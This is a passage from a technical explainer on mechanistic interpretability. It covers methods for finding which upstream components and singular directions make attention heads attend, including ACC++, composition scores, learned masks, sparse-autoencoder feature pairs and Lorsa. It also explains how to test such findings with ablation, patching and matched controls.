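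Finding the fewest pairs with the real softmax is a different problem. The head stops attending when the sum of exp((score(d, j) − score(d, s))/√R) over the other sources j exceeds 1/τ − 1. This sum is a convex function of the scores, meaning that it curves upwards. For a given number m of removed pairs, the possible results form a finite cloud of points, and a convex function always reaches its maximum at a corner of the cloud. Each corner is the farthest point in some direction. It follows that some best set of m pairs consists of the top m in a list sorted by

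Σ_j h_j Γ_ij

for some fixed weights h_j on the sources.

ACC++ sorts by a sum of exactly this form, with weights from integrated gradients, and relative attention is another choice of weights. ACC++ can therefore miss the smallest set because its weights are wrong for the case, not because it sorts. In the earlier example where the loop removed B unnecessarily, weights that ignored source 4 would have put H ahead of B, and the loop would have stopped after two pairs. There is only one order to try with two sources, but with three the number of possible orders grows roughly as the square of the number of pairs. Each further source adds to the exponent, so trying every order is infeasible for 7,552 pairs and 14 sources.

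Some evidence from other networks suggests that greedy removal often works well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* computes a lower bound on circuit size from blocking sets. Removing all the parts in a blocking set breaks every circuit, so any working circuit must contain at least one of them. On small image classifiers, the size of the greedy circuits equaled this bound in some runs. Those tests used a monotonic requirement, so they are only indirect evidence about attention.

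### The dimensions measured so far

Franco and colleagues compared ACC and ACC++ on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They tested all three models on IOI and gendered-pronoun prediction, and the two smaller ones also on a "greater-than" task, which requires completing a range of years with a later year. Under ACC++, signals along a single direction were the most common kind in all eight combinations of model and task, while ACC's signals used more directions. ACC++ circuits also had fewer components and connections on average, so using fewer dimensions did not require more components.

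Part of this difference may come from the methods' stopping thresholds rather than from better attributions. ACC brings the weight down to 1/d or less, while ACC++ stops below 2.5/d. In the earlier name-mover example, the score has to fall about a third less to reach the ACC++ threshold. Running both methods to the same final weight would separate the effect of the threshold from that of the attributions.

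The count also applies separately to each signal, meaning what one upstream component wrote for one attention decision. All the components share one subspace C under ACC, while each can have its own direction under ACC++. For example, removing component A along direction 2 and components B and E along direction 1 gives three one-dimensional signals that together span two dimensions. So a large share of one-direction signals doesn't mean that one direction explains the whole attention decision.

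Franco and colleagues value low dimension because it leaves fewer directions to explain and allows more targeted interventions. But a smaller answer leaves out more of what supported the attention. In the first table, the one-dimensional answer omits what A wrote along directions 2 and 3, which added 4 to the score and was offset only by F's −4. If a feature is spread over several singular directions, a one-dimensional signal may contain just enough of the feature that removing the signal stops the attention, but too little to show what the feature represents.

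## Other ways to find the directions that control attention

A feature can lie across several singular directions of the head that reads it, so other directions are also reasonable candidates. Other researchers take candidate directions from the weights of the earlier head that writes the signal, from activations on contrasting prompts, or from a separately trained dictionary of features. Several of them look for directions that a whole task depends on and judge those directions by the model's answer, whereas ACC and ACC++ explain one head's attention to one token on one prompt.

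### Directions taken from the head that writes

Wang and colleagues had already connected four inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, (7, 3), (7, 9), (8, 6) and (8, 10), to the name mover (9, 9). The inhibition heads write content that makes the name mover attend less to the repeated name. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for the directions along which the heads write this content.

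What a head writes depends on its OV matrix, the product of its value and output weights. In GPT-2 small this matrix has rank 64, so the SVD splits it into 64 pieces, each of which can write along only one direction. For each piece A, they computed a composition score with the name mover's QK matrix:

CS(A, Ω) = ‖AΩ‖ / (‖A‖ ‖Ω‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. If A writes along the unit vector w, the score simplifies to |w^T Ω| / ‖Ω‖. The Ω of our small example has singular values of 10 and 5, so ‖Ω‖ is 11.2. A piece that writes along u_1 scores 0.89, and a piece that writes along u_2 scores 0.45.

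Elhage and colleagues introduced this score for whole heads, but it was very noisy in models of this size. The pattern was much clearer for single pieces. One piece of head (8, 6) scored five standard deviations above that head's average, and each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece. Head (3, 0), which uses a broad range of singular directions to decide where to attend, sends its signal to the inhibition heads mostly through two pieces. But the method found no such channel between the heads that attend to the previous token and the keys of the later heads that use their output.

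The composition score uses weights and no prompts, so it measures only what the name mover could respond to. The simplified formula does not account for how much the inhibition head wrote on a given prompt, or whether that content favoured one source over another.

Merullo and colleagues tested the directions by intervening on them. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of one inhibition head usually reduced the gap between the name mover's attention to the two names by 7 to 14%, although deleting the one in (7, 3) did little. They also replaced the output of (8, 10) with a vector along its dominant direction and varied the vector's length and sign. One sign made the name mover attend less to the first name in the sentence and the other made it attend less to the second, whichever name was the right answer. The signal therefore encodes a position rather than a name. When they swapped the content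 of these directions between nearly identical prompts, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by 97.5% on average, but the answer changed in only 35% of cases.

They then tried a task with longer lists. The prompt names N objects and then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. A single direction could steer the name mover only to the first or last object. Three directions, one from each of the three most influential pieces, could steer it to the others. They sampled this three-dimensional subspace on a grid of 21 values per axis and recorded which object the name mover attended to most. Different regions corresponded to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to fragment.

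Setting the three components to the region for the correct position raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers had to know the correct answer to pick the region, so the experiment shows that the subspace can steer the model's choice, but not that the model could have found the right position itself.

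This approach is better than direct removal for finding which heads can communicate, because it covers all prompts at once. It works best when researchers already know the circuit. Merullo and colleagues also could not compute query and key composition in models with rotary position embeddings. Moving the rotation into the token vectors, as Franco and colleagues do, would allow a composition score in those models, but the score would differ for each position.

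### Learning which singular directions a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, kept the singular directions of the reading head but learned which ones to keep. They multiplied every singular value by a mask m_k between 0 and 1 and trained the masks by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, to minimise

loss = KL(original output, masked output) + λ × (sum of the masks)

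KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term pushes masks towards zero, so a direction remains only if the model's predictions depend on it. Ahmad and colleagues trained masks this way for the QK matrix, the OV matrix and both MLP matrices throughout GPT-2 small. The QK matrices alone have 144 × 64 = 9,216 masks. They trained on contrasting prompts, and when a mask removed content from an OV or MLP matrix, they replaced it with the corresponding content from a corrupted prompt. The QK masks only shrink the singular values.

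Setting a QK mask to zero deletes one direction from the head for every token pair and every prompt. Choosing which masks to set to zero is a search for C alone, with M fixed to include every upstream component. In the small example, masking direction 1 lowers the score from 55 to −5, as does removing B's output along u_1, but masking doesn't show that B was responsible.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Same prediction as the full model |
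|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Greater-than | 95% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gendered pronouns | 97% | 0.13 | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues call these faithful reconstructions, but accuracy on IOI fell from 79% to 70%, which is not negligible. The 33% for the greater-than task looks worse than it is, because any later year is correct and the model can easily switch from one valid year to another.

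The heads that kept many QK directions on IOI were largely those that Wang and colleagues had identified. One head can evidently do several things along different directions. In head (9, 6), one retained direction separated names (average value 3.5) from action words such as "went" (average −4.4). Another responded to names, and more strongly to their first mention. The direction with the largest singular value responded to the first token of the prompt 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other token.

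The masks are useful for finding a single short list of directions for a task rather than a separate list for each prompt. However, because training preserves the model's output, it can discard a direction that controls where a head attends if other heads make up for the change. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the output doesn't establish each direction's causal role. They tested only GPT-2 small, and the masks can select only among the existing singular directions.

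### Swapping subspaces between prompts

Another family of methods begins with a hypothesis about what the model represents. Suppose we think that a certain vector records whether the answer came first or second in a story. We run the model on an original prompt and on a contrasting one where that property differs, then replace part of the original vector h_o with the corresponding part of the contrasting vector h_c:

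h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o

In this interchange intervention, P projects onto the subspace that supposedly carries the property. If the hypothesis is right, the model should give the answer that the changed property implies.

Distributed alignment search finds the subspace by learning a rotation of the activation space. It swaps the first few rotated coordinates between prompts and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the model gives the predicted answers as often as possible. The method can choose any subspace of a given size, and we saw that a freely chosen direction can always stop a head's attention on one prompt. Having to use the same subspace for many pairs of prompts makes an accidental solution less likely, although researchers dispute whether such subspaces can still be misleading.

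In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used a more restricted search. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories like one where Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model has to report what one of them believes a container holds. They hypothesized that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second of its kind, then places a copy of the right drink's label at the final token, where it acts as a pointer. Under this hypothesis, attention heads match the pointer to the same label at the drink's own token, which acts as an address, and copy the drink to the final token. The researchers call this a lookback.

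The candidate directions for a label's subspace were the singular vectors of residual stream activations recorded at one layer and token for 500 prompts. A mask was trained on 80 pairs of prompts to select the directions that raised the logit of the answer the hypothesis predicted, with a penalty for each direction kept. Another 80 pairs were used for validation. These singular vectors describe how activations vary across prompts and need not be related to the singular vectors of any head's QK matrix.

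In one test, the answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The contrasting story used different drinks, and its answer was the first one, "tea". Swapping the chosen subspace at the final token between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Neither prompt would have produced "beer" on its own, but it is the first drink in the original story, as one would expect if the subspace carried only a label for order. After layer 56 the same kind of swap produced "tea", so by then the final token contained the drink itself. The lookback must have happened between layers 52 and 56.

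Prakash and colleagues compared the subspace with each head's query weights to see which heads might read the pointer. They scaled the columns of a layer's query matrix to length 1, multiplied it by the subspace's directions, split the result into one block per head, and computed the size of each block. A large block means the head's query is sensitive to the subspace. Heads in the later layers had the largest values, which fits the timing of the lookback. But this comparison uses only the query weights, so it doesn't test whether the key at the drink's token matches, or whether removing the subspace would change a particular head's attention.

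A learned subspace may also be specific to the prompts used to learn it. When the researchers examined BigToM, an existing collection of stories about beliefs, they found signs of the same mechanism, but the pointer occupied a considerably different subspace. A head's singular directions, by contrast, are the same for every prompt. Interchange interventions are the better choice for studying a definable variable that passes through many tokens and heads, if one can write contrasting prompts that change only that variable. They also don't require selecting a head first.

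### Comparing matching and non-matching tokens

Contrasting examples can also reveal directions inside a head without any training. Lee and colleagues, whose toy model showed features crowding into too few dimensions, collect a head's queries q and keys k in two groups. In one group the key has the property that the query calls for, and in the other it doesn't. They average the matrix q k^T over each group and subtract:

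ΔC = average of q k^T for matches − average of q k^T for mismatches

The SVD of ΔC gives the query-side and key-side directions for the property. The rank of ΔC is taken to be the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

For example, suppose queries and keys each have two numbers. The first encodes a category as +1 or −1, and the second encodes something unrelated. The product of the first numbers is 1 when the categories match and −1 when they don't. Each of the other products has the same average in both cases. ΔC therefore has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so it has rank 1 and isolates the category.

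The researchers applied this to heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pick out list items of a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each gave a rank-1 matrix. The researchers swapped the parts of two tokens' keys that lay in the resulting five-dimensional subspace. This moved attention from the token in the requested category towards the other token, much more than swapping the parts in a random subspace of the same size did. The shift was not complete, so these heads must use other information as well.

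They also studied prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of the objects. Information about the object's place in the order took up two or three dimensions, and information about its identity took up nine or ten. Exchanging both moved most of the attention to the wrong box. Dividing the query into these two parts and a remainder also divides the attention score, which shows how much of the score the known features leave unexplained.

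Order therefore occupies only a few dimensions in this model, as it does in GPT-2 small's list subspace. Prakash and colleagues used a different method to find labels for order in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. All three studies used short, regular lists or stories, so they don't show how models keep track of order in ordinary text.

This method is a good alternative when a feature has several dimensions that the singular directions of Ω might divide awkwardly. However, researchers must know in advance which property to look for, and the method doesn't identify the upstream components that supplied it. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using this method's directions, instead of the singular directions, as the candidates in ACC++. This would work because an upstream component's contribution to the query also splits along these directions, and researchers would still fix them before looking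 at the prompt under study.

### Splitting the score into pairs of features

If we have a sparse autoencoder for a layer, we can write each token vector as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, substitute these sums for both tokens in the score formula. With a_i as the strength of feature f_i in the destination and b_j as the strength of feature f_j in the source,

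score(d, s) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i^T Ω f_j) + terms with a constant or an error

Each term is the amount that one destination feature and one source feature together add to the score. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, the part in brackets depends only on weights. One can compute it once and multiply it by the feature strengths for each prompt.

The list is longer than with the SVD because every query-side feature can interact with every key-side feature. With 50 active features in each token, there are 2,500 terms, compared with 64 from the SVD for a head in GPT-2 small. But each term pairs two features that researchers have already tried to describe, so they can often interpret it immediately.

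Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that attend back to "Sally" responded partly to names in general and partly to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the earlier "Sally" token, only for calculating the attention scores of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

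They had to do this to about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of all the rest, so they suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending. Even a correct explanation of one head's attention may therefore explain little about a large model's answer.

In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries reduced attention in the first group, increased it in the second, and changed the answer to "No".

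Like the 2024 noise rule, the method splits the raw score, so a large term may not affect the attention weights. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition doesn't directly explain how tokens compete for attention. They can inspect the terms for other positions, including negative ones, but can't automatically find the important ones. Some traces also end in error terms, which contain whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The approach suits questions about meaning, and large models that already have good autoencoders. For questions about sufficiency, direct removal is more suitable because it compares all the sources and leaves no unexplained error.

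### Replacing the attention layer

All the methods so far examine the model's own heads, but if several heads share one function, the explanation of any one of them will be incomplete. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for a whole attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It has thousands of heads, each writing along a single direction, and only the most active ones contribute at each token. Training minimises the squared difference between the replacement's output and the original layer's.

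For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 new heads replaced the 12 in each layer, with 64 active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. Each model's new heads were trained on 800 million tokens. About a quarter of the new heads did something that the original model spread over several heads. One of them, which predicts a repeated "you", corresponded almost equally to two original heads.

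The new heads can be very specific. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three of them fetched the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to last digits of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three.

The new heads have one-dimensional outputs, but this doesn't help find the directions that control attention, because their queries and keys have as many dimensions as in the original model. The stand-in became less accurate with fewer dimensions. To limit the number of parameters, groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama share the same query and key weights. He and colleagues consider this sharing a significant limitation and suggest that computing attention may need several dimensions. One could still apply ACC++ to a Lorsa head, since it has a QK matrix, but the result would explain the stand-in, and the original model only approximately.

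*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also describes a way to train an existing model further so that its attention becomes sparse. In GPT-2, 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads then accounted for 90% of the attention-based influence between features. This suits someone who can choose which model to use, but it doesn't explain why the original model attended where it did.

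### Splitting by component alone

The simplest alternative doesn't use directions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) splits a head's scores by upstream component, using one run of the model and no training. It measures a component's influence on the head as the standard deviation of the component's contributions across the source tokens. A component that adds the same amount to every score has a standard deviation of zero, which is appropriate because the softmax's output doesn't change. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within layers between this measure and the damage from cutting a component off from later attention layers was between 0.72 and 0.96.

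The standard deviation doesn't show which source benefits, though. In the example where we tried ACC and ACC++, B contributes (1, 0, 0, −6) to the four scores and A contributes (3, 0, 0, 0). The standard deviations are 2.8 for B and 1.3 for A, so B appears more than twice as influential. But, as we saw, removing A's output lowers the target's weight much more than removing B's.

Chen and colleagues also trace credit for an answer backwards through the model. On 100 IOI prompts, the inhibition heads typically ranked first among the earlier heads feeding the name movers' queries. Components in layer 0 also received high credit, but they did so whether or not the prompt contained the task, behaving like a constant offset. Only a comparison with control prompts, in which no name repeats, showed this. The method is convenient for quickly identifying which components to investigate before searching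 for the directions they use.

| Method | Unit found | Training needed | Contrasting prompts needed | Effect measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC++ | Component–direction pairs for one attention decision | None | No | Attention |
| Merullo and colleagues: composition scores | Directions along which one head writes to another | None | No, but a known circuit | Attention and the answer |
| Ahmad and colleagues: learned masks | Singular directions that a task needs | Masks | Yes | The answer |
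| Distributed alignment search | Any subspace that carries a chosen variable | A rotation | Yes | The answer |
| Prakash and colleagues: masks over activation directions | A subspace that carries a chosen variable | Masks | Yes | The answer |
| Lee and colleagues: contrastive covariance | Query and key subspaces for a chosen property | None | Yes, or contrasting tokens in one prompt | Attention |
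| Kamath and colleagues: feature pairs | Pairs of query-side and key-side features | Sparse autoencoders | No | Attention and the answer |
| He and colleagues: Lorsa | New heads with one-dimensional outputs | A stand-in for each attention layer | No | The answer |
| Chen and colleagues: component contributions | Upstream components and paths | None | No, except to expose constant offsets | The answer |

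## Checking that the subspace found is a cause

ACC++ tests a subspace using a head's attention, while several of the alternatives use the model's answer. A subspace can pass either test and fail the other. We check the attention first because it takes almost no work. We then change the signal in the running model and check whether other changes of the same size have as much effect.

### Recomputing the head's attention

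After the search, we subtract the selected pairs from the destination vector, or from all the source vectors, and recompute the attention weights. As we saw, the new weight is guaranteed to be below τ for ACC++ and at most 1/d for ACC, so we learn nothing new about the model if this check passes. If it fails, there is usually a mistake in the code, provided that we ran the head itself on the edited vectors instead of subtracting the same rows of Γ again.

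Running the head also reveals the small error caused by holding the layer norm's scaling factor fixed during the search. If a removal shortens the destination vector by 1%, the layer norm scales up what is left by about 1%, and every score in the row grows by about 1%. This rarely matters, but a head close to the threshold can end up on the wrong side of it.

Even a correct result covers only the direct effect on one head. Suppose the signal comes from head (8, 6) and we are studying head (9, 9). In the running model, the MLP of layer 8 also reads the output of (8, 6) and adds its own output at the same token. Without the signal, the MLP's output would change, which might restore the attention or weaken it further. The recomputation keeps the MLP's original output, so it measures how (9, 9) depends on its input, but not what would happen if (8, 6) stopped writing along these directions.

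### Changing the signal in a running model

To test whether a signal affects the answer, we run the model again with the signal removed or boosted (multiplied by a factor above 1). Franco and Crovella did this for ACC on the IOI task and concluded that the signals causally affect the model's performance. Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment with ACC++. Intervening on its lower-dimensional signals changed IOI performance substantially, while intervening on random signals had a much weaker effect. The search for a signal uses only attention weights, so this result was not guaranteed. Part of the effect may come from the choice of heads, though, because the traces start from components that directly affect the correct answer's logit.

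The interventions barely changed the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the original and modified streams was very high for both methods, and with ACC++ the stream's length also stayed nearly the same. Franco and colleagues take this as evidence that the change in the model's behaviour wasn't merely the result of a grossly abnormal input.

Cosine similarity can be high even when an intervention disturbs a lot. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.99 still means that their difference is √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14 times as long as either one. Token vectors also tend to share a large common part, which keeps their similarity high even when the rest changes. Suppose every token has a 10 in its first coordinate, and only the second coordinate distinguishes tokens. Changing (10, 1) to (10, 0) deletes everything specific to the token, yet the cosine similarity is 0.995. For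 this reason, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, subtract the mean before every comparison. Doing so here would better measure how much the intervention disturbed.

### Patching from another prompt

Activation patching is another way to test a signal. The replacement value comes from a second prompt, so it is at least one that the model produces on real text. Using patching to search would take 7,552 runs to cover every component–direction pair for head (9, 9) on a single pair of prompts, but patching takes little compute once a search has narrowed the list to a few pairs. Franco and Crovella add that patching may miss alternative pathways and can cause later components to compensate.

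The result of patching depends on the second prompt. Suppose a direction marks a name as a repeat. If both prompts repeat a name in the same place, the direction has the same value in both, so patching it changes nothing, even if the head relies on it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, notes that the result also varies with the method of corrupting the prompt, the location and width of the patched window, and the measure of the effect. A negative result from a single setup is therefore weak evidence that the subspace is not a cause.

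### Errors that matched controls can catch

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines three ways removing a single head of GPT-2 small can mislead. One was a programming error in existing code. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication instead of before it.

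For example, suppose two heads output a single number each, 3 and 1, and the output matrix writes the 3 as (3, 3) and the 1 as (1, −1). The layer then adds (4, 2) to the residual stream. Removing the head that output 3 leaves (1, −1). Setting the first number of (4, 2) to zero instead gives (0, 2), which still contains content from both heads, since the 2 is the sum of 3 from the first head and −1 from the second.

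In Huang's test, the effects of the faulty and the correct ablation had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and the five heads with the largest effects were entirely different. We could make the same mistake in an ACC++ search when computing what each upstream head wrote. Checking that the rows of Γ add up to the scores wouldn't reveal it, because the slices of the layer's output also add up to the right total. We have to check that each head's vector is computed from that head's own 64 numbers before the output matrix.

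The next problem was that accuracy was a poor measure of performance. The model scored 99.5% on the main task, copying a word from a repeated list of four, and 0% on a comparison task of simple addition. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100% a model can lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). IOI has the same problem, since GPT-2 small favours the right name on 99.3% of prompts. Merullo and colleagues nearly closed the gap between the two names' logits but changed the answer in only 35% of cases. Reporting the logit gap avoids most of this problem.

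Huang then tested whether the selected heads mattered more than other heads. He chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured them on 100 others. On the new prompts, removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the selected heads.

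But removing the selected heads also hurt the addition task. It hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than addition, and about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a larger rerun with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. So the selected heads reliably matter for copying, but perhaps because they matter for the model's predictions in general. Four of the five are in the first two layers.

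For a subspace, one needs controls for both the directions and the head:

- Remove a random subspace of the same dimension from the input of the same head. Its directions should come from the head's query space (or key space, for a source-side signal), and the removed vectors should be as long as those in the real test. A direction drawn from all 768 dimensions would lie mostly outside that space, so almost any signal would beat it.
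- Remove the original subspace from the inputs of other heads. If this does as much damage, the subspace contains something that many parts of the model use, and we can't attribute the effect to the head under study.

A selected signal also has an unfair advantage over a random one because it was the best of several thousand candidates. We can reduce this advantage by choosing the directions on some prompts and testing them on others. We can also repeat the whole search with randomly rotated singular directions, so that the control is the best of many candidates too.

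### Why the effect on the answer can mislead

Later heads can compensate for a removal, which is known as self-repair or the hydra effect. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the copying. If a removal lowers the logit gap by 2 through one name mover and a backup restores 1.5, we measure a fall of only 0.5 and underestimate the signal's effect. Franco and Crovella point out that tracing with a single run avoids self-repair, since it removes nothing that later components could compensate for. We lose that advantage when we intervene to test the signal's effect on the answer. We can measure the compensation by running the intervention twice, once normally and once with the later components frozen at their original outputs. However, freezing creates a combination of activations that the model would never produce.

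A signal can also appear useless because another signal is enough without it. ACC++ handles this within one head by removing signals until the attention falls, but it doesn't do the same across heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found that language models contain several sparse sub-circuits that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

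We therefore need to remove signals together as well as separately. Quirke did this for sets of five heads, testing all 31 non-empty subsets of each set. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one head accounted for most of the effect for arithmetic, but in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the effect for questions about digits depended on the five heads in combination.

Removal can overstate an effect if it creates an input unlike anything in training. Huang used zero ablation and concedes that part of the measured damage may come from this. For a signal, we can instead use mean ablation along the chosen direction. Suppose the component writes 6 along u_1 on this prompt and 5 on average over similar prompts. Zero ablation removes all 6, whereas mean ablation removes only the 1 specific to this prompt. If the head still attends after mean ablation but not after zero ablation, it depends on something the component writes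 on all such prompts.

One can also make the average more specific. Adler and colleagues average a head's attention between each pair of token types (entries in the vocabulary) over a corpus, then replace the head's real attention with that average. Early in training, this replacement left the loss on real text unchanged when applied to every head in three Pythia models. It began to raise the loss around the time the models learned to copy repeated patterns from their context. A similar average for signals would preserve what a component usually writes at a given token and remove what it writes because of the surrounding text.

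### The dispute over misleading subspaces

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching a subspace can change the answer through a route the model wasn't using, which Quirke calls a dormant pathway. This requires two perpendicular directions, a and b. The activation along a differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The activation along b affects the output but is the same in both prompts, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between their answers. The misleading subspace is the line halfway between them, v = (a + b)/√2.

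| | Along a | Along b |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Contrasting prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Original, patched along a | −1 | 0 |
| Original, patched along b | 1 | 0 |
| Original, patched along v | 0 | −1 |

Patching along a changes the activation without affecting the output, and patching along b leaves the activation unchanged. Patching along v sets the component along b to −1, a value that neither prompt produced, and this changes the output. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most can easily find v, and we would wrongly conclude that the model uses v to represent the difference between the prompts.

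Wu and colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so a test for illusions may reject a good explanation. They also attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Neither side disputes that patching along v changes the output, but they disagree about when such a change is evidence of how the model normally works.

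Direct removal alone does not avoid the problem. Removing the original prompt's content along v subtracts ½ from both coordinates and leaves (½, −½), so it also introduces content along b. The choice of directions helps because every singular direction with a nonzero singular value lies in the space that the head reads, so none can include a part like a that the head ignores on all inputs. We also can't tilt a direction towards b to get the result we want, since the head's weights fix all the directions in advance.

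A related error is still possible inside the head. Suppose √R = 1 and there are four source positions, with the three non-target sources scoring 0. Component A adds 5 to the target's score. Component G adds 6 along direction 1 and −6 along direction 2, which cancel. The target's attention weight is 0.98. ACC++ would rank G's output along direction 1 highest, and removing it lowers the weight to 0.11, so the loop would stop there and return G without A. It's true that the head would not have attended without G's output along direction 1. But removing all of G's output leaves the weight at 0.98, so it would be misleading to name G as the reason for the attention. A quick test for this error is to remove each selected component's entire output from the head's input and see whether the attention falls.

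In a running model, dormant pathways can also reappear in other components. Suppose a feature lies halfway between u_1 and u_2, and an upstream head writes it as 1 along each. Removing only the part along u_1 leaves 0 and 1. The difference between the two coordinates was 0 and is now 1, so a later MLP that responds to this difference may change the answer, even though it had no role on the original prompt. The guarantee about attention still holds, but an effect on the answer doesn't prove that the signal acted through the head under study. We can test this by editing only that head's input and leaving the residual stream unchanged for every other component. If the answer changes only when we edit the stream itself, some other component is responsible.

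### Necessity, sufficiency and transfer

A set of signals is necessary for the attention if the head stops attending when we remove the set and keep everything else in the prompt. It is sufficient if the head still attends when we remove everything else. ACC and ACC++ search for necessary sets, but neither checks whether those sets are sufficient. Checking this takes one more softmax, on the sum of only the selected rows of Γ.

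A signal can be necessary for a head to attend without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. In the earlier example, the name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.59 among 14 source positions. If we count the head as attending only when the weight is above one half, a signal that adds 3 to the raw score is necessary, because removing it brings the weight below that threshold. It isn't sufficient, because with nothing else in the scores it would give "Mary" a weight of only 0.10, barely above the uniform share of 0.07. If √R = 1 and two signals each add 10 to the target's score while three other sources score 0, either signal is sufficient and neither is necessary.

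Transfer to other prompts is a stronger requirement, and Quirke tested it on attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, removing five heads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875 nats for questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 nats for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's original output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the drop. Information about the task could also be read from the selected heads. These results suggest that the leading head represents which operation to perform.

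Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats, but copying from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was evidently carrying general content from the prompt rather than the operation. None of the heads tested this way transferred a computation cleanly.

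These experiments covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The same kind of intervention did recover known reusable states when the target prompt left the task open. In small models trained for the purpose, it recovered a state that could override the prompt in only one of three training runs. The failures therefore don't prove that the larger models have no transferable state.

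A signal can cause a head's attention on one prompt even if the head uses a different signal on the next, so a claim about one attention decision doesn't require the signal to transfer to other prompts. But if we say that a direction means "the second name" or "the repeated name" in general, we should be able to add it to the model's activations on a new prompt and predict where the attention will move.

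### A short checklist

1. Run the head on the edited vectors and confirm that the weight falls below τ.
2. Check that each upstream head's output comes from before the layer mixes its heads.
3. Remove each selected component's whole output, to catch parts that cancel.
4. Keep only the selected pairs and see whether the head still attends.
5. Edit the head's input alone, then the residual stream, and measure the logit gap both times.
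6. Compare the effect with random directions from the same space and with the same subspace removed from other heads, using new prompts.
7. Replace the signal with its average as well as with zero.
8. Freeze the later components to measure self-repair, and remove possible substitutes together.
9. Before giving a direction a general meaning, add it to other prompts, with controls that keep the answer or the operation the same.

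## From one attention decision to a circuit, and what its signals say

A signal that passes these checks explains why one head attended to one token. Often the signal comes from another head, whose own attention also needs explaining. Franco and colleagues therefore repeat the search for each head that supplied a signal, then for the heads that sent signals to those heads, and so on back to the first layer. This produces a circuit for a single prompt. Its nodes are components at particular tokens, and its edges are signals.

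### Tracing back from the answer

The trace starts at the end of the model. The residual stream at the final token is a sum, so we can measure how much each component directly adds to the logit of the answer. From there:

1. List the components that directly raise the answer's logit.
2. For each attention head on the list, search for the signals that made it attend to its source token, once on the destination side and once on the source side.
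3. Draw an edge to the head from every component that supplied a signal. If that component is itself a head, add its own attention decision to the list.
4. Stop when there are no attention decisions left to explain.

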